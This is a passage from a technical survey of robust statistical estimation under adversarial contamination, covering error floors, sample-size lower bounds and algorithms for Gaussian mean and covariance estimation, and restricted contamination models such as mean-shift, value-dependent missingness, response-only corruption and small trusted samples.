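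Oliveira and colleagues quantify the error between these cases. Their methods compare the covariance of the data with a guess, Σ̂, at the clean covariance Σ. An imperfect guess adds an error of order √(ετ), where τ is the difference between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Σ̂ − Σ. At ε = 0.01, a guess accurate to within 0.02 in every direction adds at most about 0.02, the same order as the error with known covariance. With no guess and a largest variance of 1, the added error can be 0.1.

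The hard step is getting a good guess from contaminated data, for which known fast methods need about d² samples. *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (2018) gives evidence that fast methods cannot avoid this requirement in a closely related problem, fitting a linear model to Gaussian inputs of unknown covariance. A statistical query (SQ) algorithm cannot bring the error below order √ε unless it makes exponentially many queries or uses queries that each take about d² samples to answer. With about d²/ε² samples, a fast algorithm gets close to order ε. A slow algorithm needs only about d/ε² samples to reach order ε, so for d = 1,000 the fast one needs about a thousand times as much data.

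Approaching the floor is even harder when the mean is sparse. According to *Robust Sparse Mean Estimation via Sum of Squares* (2022), a known fast algorithm achieves an error of order √ε with about k²·log(d)/ε² samples when the covariance is unknown. To reduce the error to a small enough multiple of √ε, an SQ algorithm needs either super-polynomially many queries or queries that take about k⁴ samples to simulate. The proof hides a mean shift of √ε/10,001 in a distribution that matches the first three moments of a standard Gaussian. Because this constant is so small, the result does not rule out the moderate improvements that would matter in practice.

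### What sum-of-squares methods gain

Sum-of-squares methods avoid the penalty by using higher moments. They treat the clean sample as an unknown that must agree with the data on at least (1−ε)n points and have bounded k-th moments in every direction, and they write these conditions as polynomial constraints. Finding an exact solution could take exponential time, so the methods relax the problem to a large convex optimisation problem. The relaxation keeps only the consequences of the constraints that have a short proof based on the fact that squares are never negative. The moment bound must also have such a proof, as it does for Gaussians and many other distributions.

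Chen, Sridharan and Steurer (2024), in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares*, prove that the error from contamination is then at most of order

√k · ε^(1−1/k) / (1−2ε)^(1/k),

with no need to know the covariance. At ε = 0.01, leaving out the constant, this is 0.14 for k = 2, 0.064 for k = 4 and 0.050 for k = 8. The price is a sample of size d^(O(k)) and a running time of n^(O(k)). For d = 100 and k = 4, d^k is already 100 million. Most of the gain at this ε comes from the step to fourth moments, and even that step is expensive.

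When contamination is high, the approach helps even if only the variance is bounded, and about d·log d samples are then enough. The analysis uses the fact that two candidate clean samples must share at least (1−2ε)n points if each agrees with the data on (1−ε)n points. The resulting error is of order √(ε/(1−2ε)), which is optimal for every ε below one half. The best filter that Chen and colleagues cite for this setting has an error of order √ε/(1−2ε). At ε = 0.49, ignoring constants, the two errors are about 5 and 35.

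### Reweighting and its limit at one third

An ordinary filter also requires some information about the tails, because its stopping threshold depends on them. The reweighting methods of Oliveira and colleagues have no such threshold. They search for the weights that minimize the top eigenvalue, with each weight capped at 1/(n−k), where k here is the number of points they may trim. Their error is automatically smaller when the tails are lighter, so they adapt to however many moments the clean data have. Each step requires only one top eigenvector.

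The guarantee requires the trimmed fraction k/n to be below 1/3, and k/n has to be slightly larger than ε. For example, with n = 1,000, ε = 0.1, a 10% safety margin and a failure probability of 5%, the rule trims 115 points.

Their simulations used 500 Gaussian points in 5 or 10 dimensions and replaced a fraction ε of them with copies of a single point at distance 3 from the mean. Up to ε = 0.3, all four methods came close to the average of the remaining clean points. Between 0.3 and 0.4, all four broke down, and at 0.4 only one had a smaller average error than the ordinary sample mean.

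When ε was 0.45 or more, the methods found weights that gave a covariance with a smaller top eigenvalue than that of the clean data, but the weighted mean had a large error. An algorithm that may discard 45% of the data can keep all the bad points and the clean points nearest to them. Because the bad points are identical, this selection varies less than the clean data. Low variance therefore no longer indicates an accurate mean, even when the optimisation succeeds.

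Dalalyan and Minasyan's method, which starts from the geometric median and repeatedly recomputes the weights around the latest estimate, has a slightly different limit. Its rate holds for ε below (5 − √5)/10, or about 0.28, and the prescribed number of rounds grows quickly near that limit. In 100 dimensions with equal variances, their formula gives 6 rounds at ε = 0.1, 13 at 0.2 and 144 at 0.27. They can still claim a breakdown point of one half, but above 0.28 this guarantees only a finite error.

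Such limits describe the worst case, and algorithms can do better when the outliers are easier to handle. Zhang and Singer (2026), in *Robust Moment-Based Estimation via Spectral Gradient Reweighting*, prove that their method converges for ε below 1/3, but in their tests with well-separated outliers, it matched the average of the clean points almost exactly up to ε = 0.4, the highest level they tried.

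### What happens when the assumed ε is wrong

Even with a method that adapts to unknown tails, the user must still choose how much to trim. Zhang and Singer tested the effect of a wrong choice using 600 points in 10 dimensions. They made 10% of the points outliers, centred 8 units from the true mean in the direction where the clean data vary least, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

| Assumed ε (true value 0.10) | Average error |
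|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.420 |
| 0.10 | 0.0855 |
| 0.12 to 0.20 | 0.086 to 0.089 |

The large error comes from the cap on the weights. With an assumed contamination of 5%, the algorithm can discard at most 5% of the data, so half the outliers remain and make up 5/95, or 5.3%, of the total weight. At a distance of 8, they shift the mean by 0.42. When the assumed fraction is high enough, the outliers lose almost all their weight, and the remaining error is about the sampling error of 540 clean points.

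Overestimating ε had almost no effect on accuracy here because the outliers were far from the clean data and the clean distribution was symmetric. Zhang and Singer expect it to reduce accuracy in harder cases. The assumed ε must also stay below the method's limit, which leaves little room to overestimate if the true ε is already near 0.3.

Dalalyan and Minasyan show that their estimator can achieve the same rate without knowing the contaminated fraction ε, provided that it is below 0.28. They use Lepski's method, which computes an estimate for each of several assumed fractions and selects the smallest fraction whose estimate agrees with those for all larger ones, to within the guaranteed errors. In Zhang and Singer's test, the estimate for an assumed fraction of 0.05 would differ from the others by about 0.4. The method would reject it only if the guaranteed errors were small enough to rule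 out a difference that large, so loose constants in the guarantees could lead to a poor choice in practice.

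## The floor for covariance estimation

An adversary can hide a change in the covariance of the clean data, just as it can hide a change in the mean, by making two different Gaussians produce identical samples. For Gaussian data the unavoidable error is again of order ε. Fast algorithms come within a factor of log(1/ε) of this error, but they need many more samples than they do for a mean, because a covariance matrix in d dimensions has d(d+1)/2 separate entries, which for d = 100 is 5,050 numbers instead of 100.

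### Four ways to measure the error

Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have true variances of 10 and 1, and a statistician estimates them as 13 and 1.4. The true covariance matrix Σ and the estimate Σ̂ are both diagonal, with these variances as their diagonal entries, so the difference Σ̂ − Σ is diagonal with entries 3 and 0.4.

The spectral norm of the difference is 3, the largest error in the variance along any direction. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, √(3² + 0.4²) = 3.03. Both norms depend almost entirely on the error in the first coordinate, although the second coordinate's variance has the larger relative error (40% too high, compared with 30%).

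The relative versions first rescale the data so that the true variance is 1 in every direction. They apply the same two norms to

Σ^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(−1/2) − I,

where I is the identity matrix. In the example this matrix has 0.3 and 0.4 on its diagonal, so the relative spectral error is 0.4 and the relative Frobenius error is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Switching a coordinate from metres to centimetres changes the absolute errors but not the relative ones.

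Novikov (2025) points out in *Nearly Optimal Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation Beyond Gaussians* that the relative Frobenius error is never smaller than the relative spectral error and can be up to √d times as large. For example, an estimate that is 1% too high in each of 10,000 directions has a relative spectral error of 0.01 but a relative Frobenius error of 1.

### Why relative Frobenius error tracks total variation distance

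The floor depends on the total variation distance between two Gaussians, which the relative Frobenius error measures up to a constant when the Gaussians have the same mean. Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, prove that the distance between same-mean Gaussians with covariances Σ and Σ̂ is between min(1, ρ)/100 and 1.5·min(1, ρ), where ρ is the relative Frobenius error. The constants are loose, but they do not depend on the dimension.

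The reason lies in how much a single data point reveals about which Gaussian produced it. Rescaling and rotating the data leaves the total variation distance unchanged, so one can choose coordinates that are independent under both Gaussians, with variance 1 under the first and 1 + λᵢ under the second. When the λᵢ are small, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at a point x is about

λ₁(x₁² − 1)/2 + … + λ_d(x_d² − 1)/2.

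If x comes from the first Gaussian, each term has mean zero and variance λᵢ²/2. The terms are independent, so their variances add up to ρ²/2, and the sum is typically of order ρ. The total variation distance is about half the average absolute value of the sum.

Small errors in many directions can therefore add up to a large difference between distributions. When every variance is 1% too high, the distance is 0.0024 in a single coordinate but about 0.28 across 10,000 coordinates.

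### The floor in one dimension

Let N(0, v) be the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v. For small η, the densities of N(0, 1) and N(0, 1+η) cross near −1 and 1, so the two distributions differ most in the probability that a point falls between the crossings. With η = 0.1, the probability of falling between −1 and 1 is 0.683 under N(0, 1) and 0.660 under N(0, 1.1).

Raising the variance by η raises the standard deviation by about η/2. This has the same effect on the probability as moving both ends of the interval inwards by η/2. The Gaussian density at 1 is 0.242, so the total variation distance is about

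2 × 0.242 × η/2 = 0.242η.

Under Huber contamination, an adversary can make two clean distributions indistinguishable if their distance is at most ε/(1−ε), which is 0.0526 at ε = 0.05. The formula then gives η = 0.22, below the exact value of 0.24 because the approximation slightly overstates the distance at this size. Clean data with variance 1 and clean data with variance 1.24 can therefore produce the same contaminated sample. The best compromise estimate is 1.11, which is off by 11% of the true variance in both cases.

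For small ε, this minimum relative error is about 2.07ε, compared with 1.25ε standard deviations for the mean. At ε = 0.05, an adversary who can remove points as well as add them can make variances of 1 and 1.51 indistinguishable, so an error of 20% is unavoidable.

The adversary's noise again looks ordinary. If the true variance is the smaller of the two, the adversary adds points more than one standard deviation from the centre. For small ε, these points are on average 2 standard deviations from the centre, and about 5% of them are more than 3 away. If the true variance is the larger, it adds points within one standard deviation of the centre, where no test for outliers would find them.

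A simple estimator comes close to this bound. Half of a Gaussian's probability lies within 0.674 standard deviations of its mean, so dividing the median distance from the mean by 0.674 gives an estimate of the standard deviation. With 5% Huber contamination, the square of this estimate is within 13% of the true variance. If the mean is unknown, a statistician can pair the data at random and use the differences (X₁ − X₂)/√2, which have mean 0 and the same variance as the data. This roughly doubles the contamination, because one bad point spoils a pair.

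### Order ε in any dimension

In d dimensions the adversary can put the whole change into one direction, so the floor is at least as high as in one dimension. It could be much higher if the adversary were able to distort every direction that much at once. For example, a 22% change in each of 10,000 variances would produce a relative Frobenius error of 22.

With unlimited data, any two Gaussians that could have produced the same contaminated sample are within total variation distance ε/(1−ε) of each other. For small ε, the bounds of Devroye and colleagues then imply that their covariances differ by at most order ε in relative Frobenius error, whatever the dimension. An adversary who controls 5% of the data can hide a 24% change in one variance, but only about a 0.2% change in each variance when changing 10,000 at once.

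The choice of error measure matters more for the sampling error. Estimating a covariance to within ε in spectral norm takes about d/ε² samples. Estimating it to within ε in relative Frobenius error takes about d²/ε², even without contamination, according to *Robust Gaussian Covariance Estimation in Nearly-Matrix Multiplication Time* (2020). For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 1 million samples in spectral norm and 100 million in relative Frobenius error.

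As with the mean, the floor is higher if the clean data are sub-Gaussian rather than Gaussian. A variance is an average of squares, and a fraction ε of the squares can be as large as order log(1/ε), so these tail points can change the variance by order ε·log(1/ε). Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy note that no estimator can improve on that rate for sub-Gaussian data in general. For Gaussian data, they construct an estimator whose spectral error from contamination is of order ε times the largest variance, even under strong contamination. It compares smoothed medians of |v·x| in every direction v with the values expected under a candidate covariance, and it takes exponential time.

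### Matrix depth

Chen and colleagues adapt Tukey's median to covariance matrices. A candidate matrix Γ assigns the value uᵀΓu to each direction u. The matrix depth of Γ measures how evenly these values split the squared projections of the data:

depth(Γ) = min over unit vectors u of min{share of points with (u·x)² ≤ uᵀΓu, share with (u·x)² ≥ uᵀΓu}.

A matrix Γ has low depth if, in some direction u, uᵀΓu is so large that few points have (u·x)² above it, or so small that few have (u·x)² below it. The greatest possible depth for a clean Gaussian is 1/2, which requires uᵀΓu to be the median of (u·x)² in every direction. That median is 0.674² ≈ 0.455 times the variance of u·x, so the deepest matrix is 0.455Σ. The estimator finds the deepest matrix for the data and divides it by 0.455.

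The error bound follows the argument for Tukey's median. Contamination can lower the depth that the chosen matrix has among the clean points by at most ε/(1−ε). With unlimited data and ε = 0.05, this keeps the estimated variance in every direction between 0.78 and 1.27 times the true one. With n samples and ε below 1/5, Chen and colleagues prove that the squared spectral error is with high probability at most of order

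max(d/n, ε²),

provided the largest variance stays below a fixed bound. No estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

Knowing something about the structure of the covariance matrix lowers the sampling term but not the contamination term, ε². If coordinates more than k places apart are uncorrelated, as in some time series, the sampling term falls from d/n to (k + log d)/n. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, the numerator falls from 1,000 to about 17.

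The method also works for elliptical distributions, which are linear transformations of distributions that look the same from every direction. Some of these, such as the multivariate Cauchy distribution, have tails so heavy that no covariance exists. The estimator then recovers the scatter matrix, which describes the data's shape and orientation as a covariance would.

Computing the deepest matrix is hard because checking a single candidate requires a search over all directions, and there are many candidates to check. *Halfspace depths for scatter, concentration and shape matrices* (2017) notes that they form a space of dimension d(d+1)/2. Chen and colleagues consider their algorithm practical for up to about 10 dimensions, where the matrix has 55 distinct entries. Fast exact algorithms exist for the depth of a point, but *Exact and approximate computation of the scatter halfspace depth*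 (2022) describes efficient computation of the matrix version as "virtually unexplored" in two or more dimensions.

### Filtering on fourth moments

If the data have mean 0, the covariance of coordinates i and j is the mean of the product xᵢxⱼ, so one can replace each point x with the list of all its products and run a mean filter on these lists. Running the filter requires knowing how much the products of clean data should vary, which depends on fourth moments, the averages of products of four coordinates.

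For most distributions, knowing the covariance does not determine the fourth moments. For a Gaussian it does. If the variance is 1 in every direction and A is a symmetric matrix with Frobenius norm 1, the quadratic function xᵀAx has variance exactly 2. The filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues relies on this fact. In outline, it repeats four steps:

1. Compute the covariance of the remaining points and rescale them so that it becomes the identity.
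2. Find the quadratic function xᵀAx with the largest variance.
3. If that variance is only slightly above 2, return the covariance.
4. Otherwise, remove points at which the function takes extreme values, and start again.

A one-dimensional example shows what the test can detect. Suppose the clean data are N(0, 1) and 5% of the points are bad, half at 4 and half at −4. These points raise the variance to 1.75. After rescaling, the variance of x² is 4.1, about twice the Gaussian value, so the filter starts removing points. If the bad points are at 2 and −2 instead, the variance rises to 1.15, but the rescaled x² has a variance of only 1.8. The filter stops and returns an estimate 15% too high. No estimator can guarantee an error much below that at this level of contamination.

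The products make the calculation large. For d = 100, there are 5,050 distinct products, and their covariance matrix has about 25 million entries. The algorithm in *Robust Gaussian Covariance Estimation in Nearly-Matrix Multiplication Time* avoids most of this computation, and its running time grows only logarithmically with the ratio between the largest and smallest variances.

Diakonikolas and colleagues guarantee a total variation error of order ε·log(1/ε)^(3/2). Their first analysis required about d³/ε² samples, and a simple adaptation of the algorithm cut this to about d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Later analyses reduced the error to order ε·log(1/ε). At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the two errors are 0.099 and 0.046, and the floor is 0.01. The later error still exceeds the floor by a factor of log(1/ε), while filters for the mean lose only √log(1/ε). The factor is larger for covariance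 because the tails of a squared Gaussian fall more slowly than those of the Gaussian itself.

### Evidence that fast algorithms cannot do better

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that fast statistical query (SQ) algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, cannot avoid this factor. An SQ algorithm that reduces the error to order ε·log(1/ε)^(1−c), for any c between 0 and 1, needs complexity of at least d raised to a power of order log(1/ε)^(c/4). The bound applies even to spectral error, the less demanding measure, and when the statistician knows that every variance lies between 1/2 and 2.

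It does not apply if the adversary can only add points. In that case, an algorithm in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* reaches error of order ε in time that is polynomial in d but grows faster than any polynomial in 1/ε. For the mean, time polynomial in both d and 1/ε is enough under the same contamination. *Robust Gaussian Covariance Estimation in Nearly-Matrix Multiplication Time* poses as an open question whether it is also enough for the covariance.

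Fast algorithms also seem to need more samples than slow ones when only the spectral error matters. The table gives orders of magnitude for Gaussian data under strong contamination.

| Error measure | Lowest possible error | Error of fast algorithms | Samples, slow algorithms | Samples, fast algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative spectral | ε | ε·log(1/ε) | d/ε² | d²/ε² |
| Relative Frobenius | ε | ε·log(1/ε) | d²/ε² | d²/ε² |

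Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the gap in the spectral case appears even when estimating the variance in each direction only to within a factor of 2. Their construction hides a direction in which the clean data has variance of about 0.2. A few outliers along that direction make up for the missing variance, so the contaminated data has variance of about 1 in every direction. With 1% contamination, the outliers must lie about 9 from the mean along the hidden direction. They don't stand out by their distance in 10,000 dimensions, where a typical point is about 100 from the mean.

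If ε is at most c/log d, for a constant c below 1/6, an SQ algorithm needs either a number of queries exponential in d^(c/3) or queries that each take about d^(2−5c) samples to answer. This also holds under Huber contamination. The bound on the number of queries becomes large only in very high dimensions. With c = 0.1, for example, d^(c/3) does not reach 2 until d is about a billion. The result therefore supports the claim that the number of samples needed grows almost like d², but it doesn't usefully estimate the running time for a dataset of ordinary size.

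*Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) proves a corresponding lower bound for sum-of-squares methods, which include the strongest known algorithms for several robust estimation problems. The evidence for the d² requirement now comes from both the SQ and sum-of-squares models.

### Fewer samples when contamination is rare

The lower bounds on sample size concern contamination of order 1/log d. For much smaller contamination, a fast algorithm can work without needing d² samples. *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi, 2025) gives such an algorithm for sub-Gaussian data when ε is well below 1/√d. It needs only about d samples, up to logarithmic factors, while earlier polynomial-time methods needed about εd². For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.001, the requirement falls from roughly 100,000 samples to 10,000.

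The algorithm compares the inner products of pairs of points. If a fraction ε of the data adds substantially to the variance along some direction, those points must lie about 1/√ε away along it, so their inner products with each other are of order 1/ε. Two clean points have an inner product of only about √d. In the example, these values are 1,000 and 100, so the algorithm can distinguish bad pairs from clean ones. It collects all points that have an unusually large inner product with some other point, then filters within this smaller group.

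At ε = 0.01 both values are 100, so the method cannot tell them apart. Duchi and colleagues write that it "fails catastrophically" once ε reaches order 1/√d. The method also guarantees only a relative spectral error of at most 1/2, far above the floor of about 0.002 for Huber contamination at ε = 0.001. Sum-of-squares methods published at about the same time need a similar number of samples but take much longer to run.

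### Beyond Gaussian data

The fourth-moment filter can fail badly if the clean data are not Gaussian. Suppose each clean point is a standard Gaussian vector multiplied by a random factor whose square is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The covariance is still the identity, but in 100 dimensions the squared length of a point has a variance of 2,750, compared with 200 for Gaussian data. A filter designed for Gaussian data would start deleting clean points.

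Novikov's algorithm solves this problem for elliptical distributions by dividing each point by its length, which places all the data on a sphere and removes the effect of the random factor. The directions of greatest and least variance stay the same, and in high dimensions the relative sizes of the variances can also be recovered almost exactly. With about d²/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm achieves a relative Frobenius error of order ε·log(1/ε) in polynomial time, as in the Gaussian case. It does not require the clean data to have a finite mean.

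Dividing by length discards the overall scale, so the resulting scatter matrix matches the covariance only up to a constant factor. To recover the covariance, the statistician also has to estimate the average squared length, which is a one-dimensional problem but requires an assumption about the tails.

The Frobenius guarantee requires ε to be at least a constant times log(d)/√d. Even if the constant is 1, this threshold is 0.09 for d = 10,000 and 0.014 for d = 1,000,000. If the true contamination is below the threshold, the user can assume a higher value, but the guaranteed error then depends on the assumed value. The spectral guarantee only requires ε to be at least about log(d)/d, which is 0.0009 for d = 10,000. Both guarantees also need the variance to be spread over more than about log d directions.

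### Covariances with known structure

Ozminkowski, Jiang and Neykov (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Covariance Estimation with Adversarial Corruption under Constraints*, study Gaussian data whose covariance belongs to a known set K. The set must be star-shaped, meaning that it has a centre from which a straight line to any other member stays inside the set. For strong contamination with ε below 1/32, and variances between two fixed positive bounds, they show that the smallest achievable worst-case squared Frobenius error is, up to constants, at least

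min(max(ε², δ²), D²)

and at most

min(max(ε²·log²(1/ε), δ²), D²).

Here D is the diameter of K, and δ² is the sampling error, which depends on how many clearly different matrices K contains near any one member. The upper bound also requires a minimum number of samples, and about d² is always enough.

One of their examples is a covariance equal to the identity plus extra variance along one direction with at most s nonzero coordinates. The sampling term is then of order (s/n)·log(1 + d/(2s)). With d = 10,000 and s = 10, that is about 62/n, compared with 100,000,000/n for an unrestricted matrix. The structure does not reduce the contamination term.

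Ozminkowski and colleagues call the factor of log²(1/ε) between their upper and lower bounds "a small price to pay", since it is constant for any fixed ε. At ε = 0.01, the factor is 21 for the squared error, or 4.6 for the error itself. For an unrestricted Gaussian with unlimited data, the lower bound has the right order, because the floor in total variation distance, and hence in relative Frobenius error, is of order ε.

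The extra factor probably comes from how Ozminkowski and colleagues compare candidate matrices. For two candidates that are close together, they score each point by how much better it fits one than the other, then take a trimmed mean of the scores. Trimming guards against any distribution whose tails fall at the same rate as those of the scores, so it doesn't use the exact shape of the scores' distribution. It loses a factor of √log(1/ε) in Gaussian mean estimation for a similar reason. The procedure is also too slow to run in practice, and they leave finding a usable algorithm to future work.

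## Conditions that lower or remove the floor

An adversary can hide a shift in the mean of Gaussian data because its points can make up the difference between two candidate densities. This argument assumes that the adversary may place points anywhere, that the statistician has only the pooled data, and that nothing links points from the same source. Relaxing any of these assumptions can lower the floor. Some restrictions on the adversary let the error fall to zero with unlimited data, though often so slowly that the improvement is small at realistic sample sizes.

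### Outliers with the same noise as clean data

In mean-shift contamination, every point is a centre plus standard Gaussian noise. Clean points are centred at the true mean μ. The adversary chooses the centres of the bad points but not their noise.

Kotekal and Gao (2024), in *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference*, apply this model to studies that run thousands of tests at once, such as searches for genetic variants linked to a disease. The test scores for variants with no effect cluster around a common value, which correlations between the tests can shift away from zero. The other scores, which are the "outliers" in this model, come from real effects of unknown size and have their own centres.

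The contamination that created the floor in the original argument had zero density on one side of a midpoint. This is impossible in the present model, because Gaussian noise spreads every bad point over the whole line. With unlimited data, a statistician could remove the known noise and recover the distribution of the centres. More than half of the centres are at μ, so that distribution would identify μ exactly.

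The tool for removing the noise is the characteristic function, the average of e^(iωX) at a frequency ω. For a centre plus independent noise, it is the product of the characteristic functions of the two parts, and for standard Gaussian noise it equals e^(−ω²/2). Dividing by this factor leaves

(1−ε)e^(iωμ) + ε·q(ω),

where q(ω) comes from the bad points and has absolute value at most 1. If a wrong mean μ′ fits equally well at this frequency, then (1−ε)|e^(iωμ) − e^(iωμ′)| is at most 2ε. For small ε and a μ′ close to μ, the two means can therefore differ by at most about 2ε/ω, so higher frequencies leave less room for error. At ω = π/|μ − μ′| the left side equals 2(1−ε), which is more than 2ε whenever ε is below one half. No wrong mean fits at every frequency.

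Dividing by e^(−ω²/2) also magnifies the sampling error. With a million samples, that error is about 0.001 before the division, but about 0.09 after it at ω = 3 and about 3 at ω = 4. Keeping it to 0.09 at ω = 5 would take almost 9 trillion samples. The highest usable frequency therefore grows only like √log n. Kotekal and Gao prove that with k bad points among n, for k between √n and n/4, the smallest achievable error is of order

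(k/n) / √log(ek²/n).

At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, this is 0.031 with a million samples and 0.020 with a trillion, compared with 0.1 for an unrestricted adversary.

The advantage is larger when contamination is close to one half. The error still tends to zero if the clean points outnumber the bad ones by much more than √n. For a million samples, √n is 1,000, and at ε = 0.49 Kotekal and Gao's formula gives an error of 0.38, again ignoring constants, compared with a floor of 2.06 under Huber contamination.

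The shape of the noise determines how quickly the error falls. Removing the noise at frequency ω = 5 multiplies the sampling error by 13.5 for Laplace noise with variance 1, whose density has a sharp peak at the centre, and by about 268,000 for Gaussian noise with the same variance. *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (2026) accordingly finds that a polynomial number of samples is enough for Laplace noise, while Gaussian noise requires a number exponential in the inverse of the desired error. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to general noise distributions under mild conditions on the characteristic function.

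In d dimensions, a fast algorithm can match the slow ones. The algorithm in *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) reaches an error of ρ with d/ρ² + 2^(O(1/ρ²)) samples, up to small factors, for contamination up to 0.49. It computes second moments with weights that shrink rapidly for distant points, so distant outliers have little influence. It keeps only the directions in which these moments are large, and repeats this until about 1/ρ² dimensions remain, which is few enough for a brute-force search.

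### Data that go missing according to their value

In realizable contamination, the adversary can only hide points, not add or alter them. Each point x goes missing with a probability that may depend on x but never exceeds ε. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026) give examples of this dependence in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*: people with depression are more likely to submit incomplete questionnaires, and patients who tolerate a treatment badly may drop out of a trial.

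The limit on the fraction of points hidden applies at every value, so the adversary can hide some of a tail but not all of it. Hiding a tenth of the points at each value above the mean of a Gaussian shifts the mean by only 0.042 standard deviations, compared with 0.195 for deleting the top tenth of all points.

Suppose two candidate means are a distance δ apart. At a distance x from their midpoint, one density is e^(δx) times the other. Hiding points can mask a ratio of at most 1/(1−ε), which is 1.11 at ε = 0.1. For δ = 0.05, the ratio exceeds this limit more than 2.1 standard deviations from the midpoint, where about 3.5% of the data lie. For δ = 0.02, it exceeds the limit only beyond 5.3 standard deviations, where about one point in 7 million lies. Enough data will therefore reveal any gap, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with 1/δ².

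Verchand, Pensia and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional estimation with missing data*, prove that the smallest achievable error, for ε not too close to 1, is of order

ε / √log(1 + ε²n/d).

At constant ε, the error for the mean is about 1/√log(n/d). To halve it, a statistician has to raise n/d to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. The error for a covariance matrix, measured in relative spectral norm, falls faster, as 1/log(n/d).

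These estimators get their information from the tail points that a filter or a trimmed mean would discard. They can also work when ε exceeds one half. At ε = 0.6, for example, hiding points can mask a density ratio of up to 2.5, but the ratio is larger than 2.5 far enough into the tails.

Fast algorithms need many more samples than the statistical minimum. For constant ε and an error of ρ, Verchand and colleagues show that about d·e^(1/ρ²) samples are necessary and sufficient, but statistical query algorithms need roughly d^(1/ρ²) unless they make exponentially many queries. Ignoring constants, that is about 5,500 samples compared with 100 million when d = 100 and ρ = 0.5. Diakonikolas and colleagues find a similar gap and give an algorithm that nearly matches their lower bound by using high moments instead of tail counts. In high dimensions, the lower bound of Verchand and colleagues rules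 out an earlier formula, quoted by Diakonikolas and colleagues, that adds d and the exponential instead of multiplying them.

### Corrupted responses with clean inputs

Regression predicts a response y from a list of p inputs X. In the standard linear model, y equals X·β plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the task is to estimate the coefficients β. If an adversary can corrupt both inputs and responses, the floor is of order σε. In *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) study an adversary that corrupts only the responses, replacing each with probability ε by any value, which may depend on the inputs.

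With one input, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the adversary can hide an error of 0.14 in the mean response at a given input value x, as it can in the mean of any Gaussian. An error of b in the slope changes the mean response by bx, so the hidden error in the slope is 0.14 at x = 1 but only 0.047 at x = 3. A statistician can therefore reduce the error by keeping only the points with large inputs and fitting a line that minimises the sum of absolute errors. Among a million standard Gaussian inputs, about 2,700 are more than 3 from zero, enough to keep the sampling error below 0.01.

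Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the best possible error with p Gaussian inputs is of order

σ(√(p/n) + ε/√log(nε²/p + e)).

Inputs with heavier tails give a faster rate because more of them are large. With Laplace tails, for example, the square root around the logarithm disappears. An earlier paper claimed that an error of order ε was unavoidable with clean inputs, but Diakonikolas and colleagues found that its proof used contamination that also altered the inputs.

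With many inputs, almost all the points are about equally far from the origin, so the statistician cannot just select the farthest ones. The optimal estimator looks for points that lie far out along each direction separately, which requires an infeasible search over directions. Ordinary median regression is fast but has an error of order σε, and a statistical query (SQ) lower bound suggests that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on that order.

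The result also requires every response's chance of corruption to be at most ε. If only the average chance is limited to ε, the error again has a floor of order σε. At ε = 0.1, an adversary could then corrupt every response whose input is more than 1.64 from zero, leaving no clean responses where the slope is easiest to measure. If instead the corrupted noise does not depend on the inputs, the error is of order σ√(p/n)/(1−ε). Ignoring constants, 10% contamination then raises the error by only about 11%.

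The table compares the error from contamination at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and setting d or p to 100 where either appears in the formula.

| What the adversary can do | A million samples | A trillion samples | Fast algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add any points | 0.10 | 0.10 | Reach this order |
| Choose the centres of bad points | 0.03 | 0.02 | Reach this order |
| Hide each point with probability at most ε | 0.05 | 0.02 | Need far more samples |
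| Replace each response with probability ε | 0.05 | 0.02 | Appear limited to order ε |

### A small trusted sample

A statistician who can verify that m points are clean can average them and ignore the rest. The error is then about √(d/m), which falls to zero as m grows. It is smaller than the floor for the contaminated data once m exceeds d divided by the square of that floor. The table gives this threshold for d = 100, using the exact one-dimensional floors.

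| Clean data and adversary | Trusted points, ε = 0.1 | Trusted points, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, Huber contamination | 5,100 | 620,000 |
| Gaussian, strong contamination | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| Variance at most 1, Huber contamination | 800 | 9,800 |

Trusted data are most useful when contamination is heavy or little is known about the tails. For Gaussian data with 1% contamination, verifying enough points to reduce the error below the floor would often take more effort than the improvement is worth.

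Combining the trusted points with the contaminated data may reduce how many trusted points are needed, but only to a limited extent. At ε = 0.1, Huber contamination can make two means 0.28 apart produce identical contaminated data, so only the trusted points can distinguish them. The best possible test chooses the wrong mean a third of the time with 10 trusted points and 16% of the time with 51. In any dimension d, a trusted sample much smaller than 1/ε² therefore cannot lower the floor much, while one much larger than d/ε² always can.

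A trusted sample can also help a fast algorithm estimate the clean covariance. With ε = 0.01, d = 100 and 10,000 trusted points, the estimated variance in each direction is within about 20% of the truth. By the earlier bound for reweighting with an imperfect guess, this accuracy cuts the added error from order 0.1 to about 0.06. Averaging the trusted points alone would give an error of 0.1.

Far fewer verified points are enough when most of the data is bad. The contaminated data may then be consistent with several very different means, and the statistician only has to choose among them. If two candidates are 6 standard deviations apart, a single verified point identifies the right one with 99.9% probability. Qiao and Valiant (2017) call this use of a small verified sample the semi-verified model in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*.

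### Data that arrive in batches

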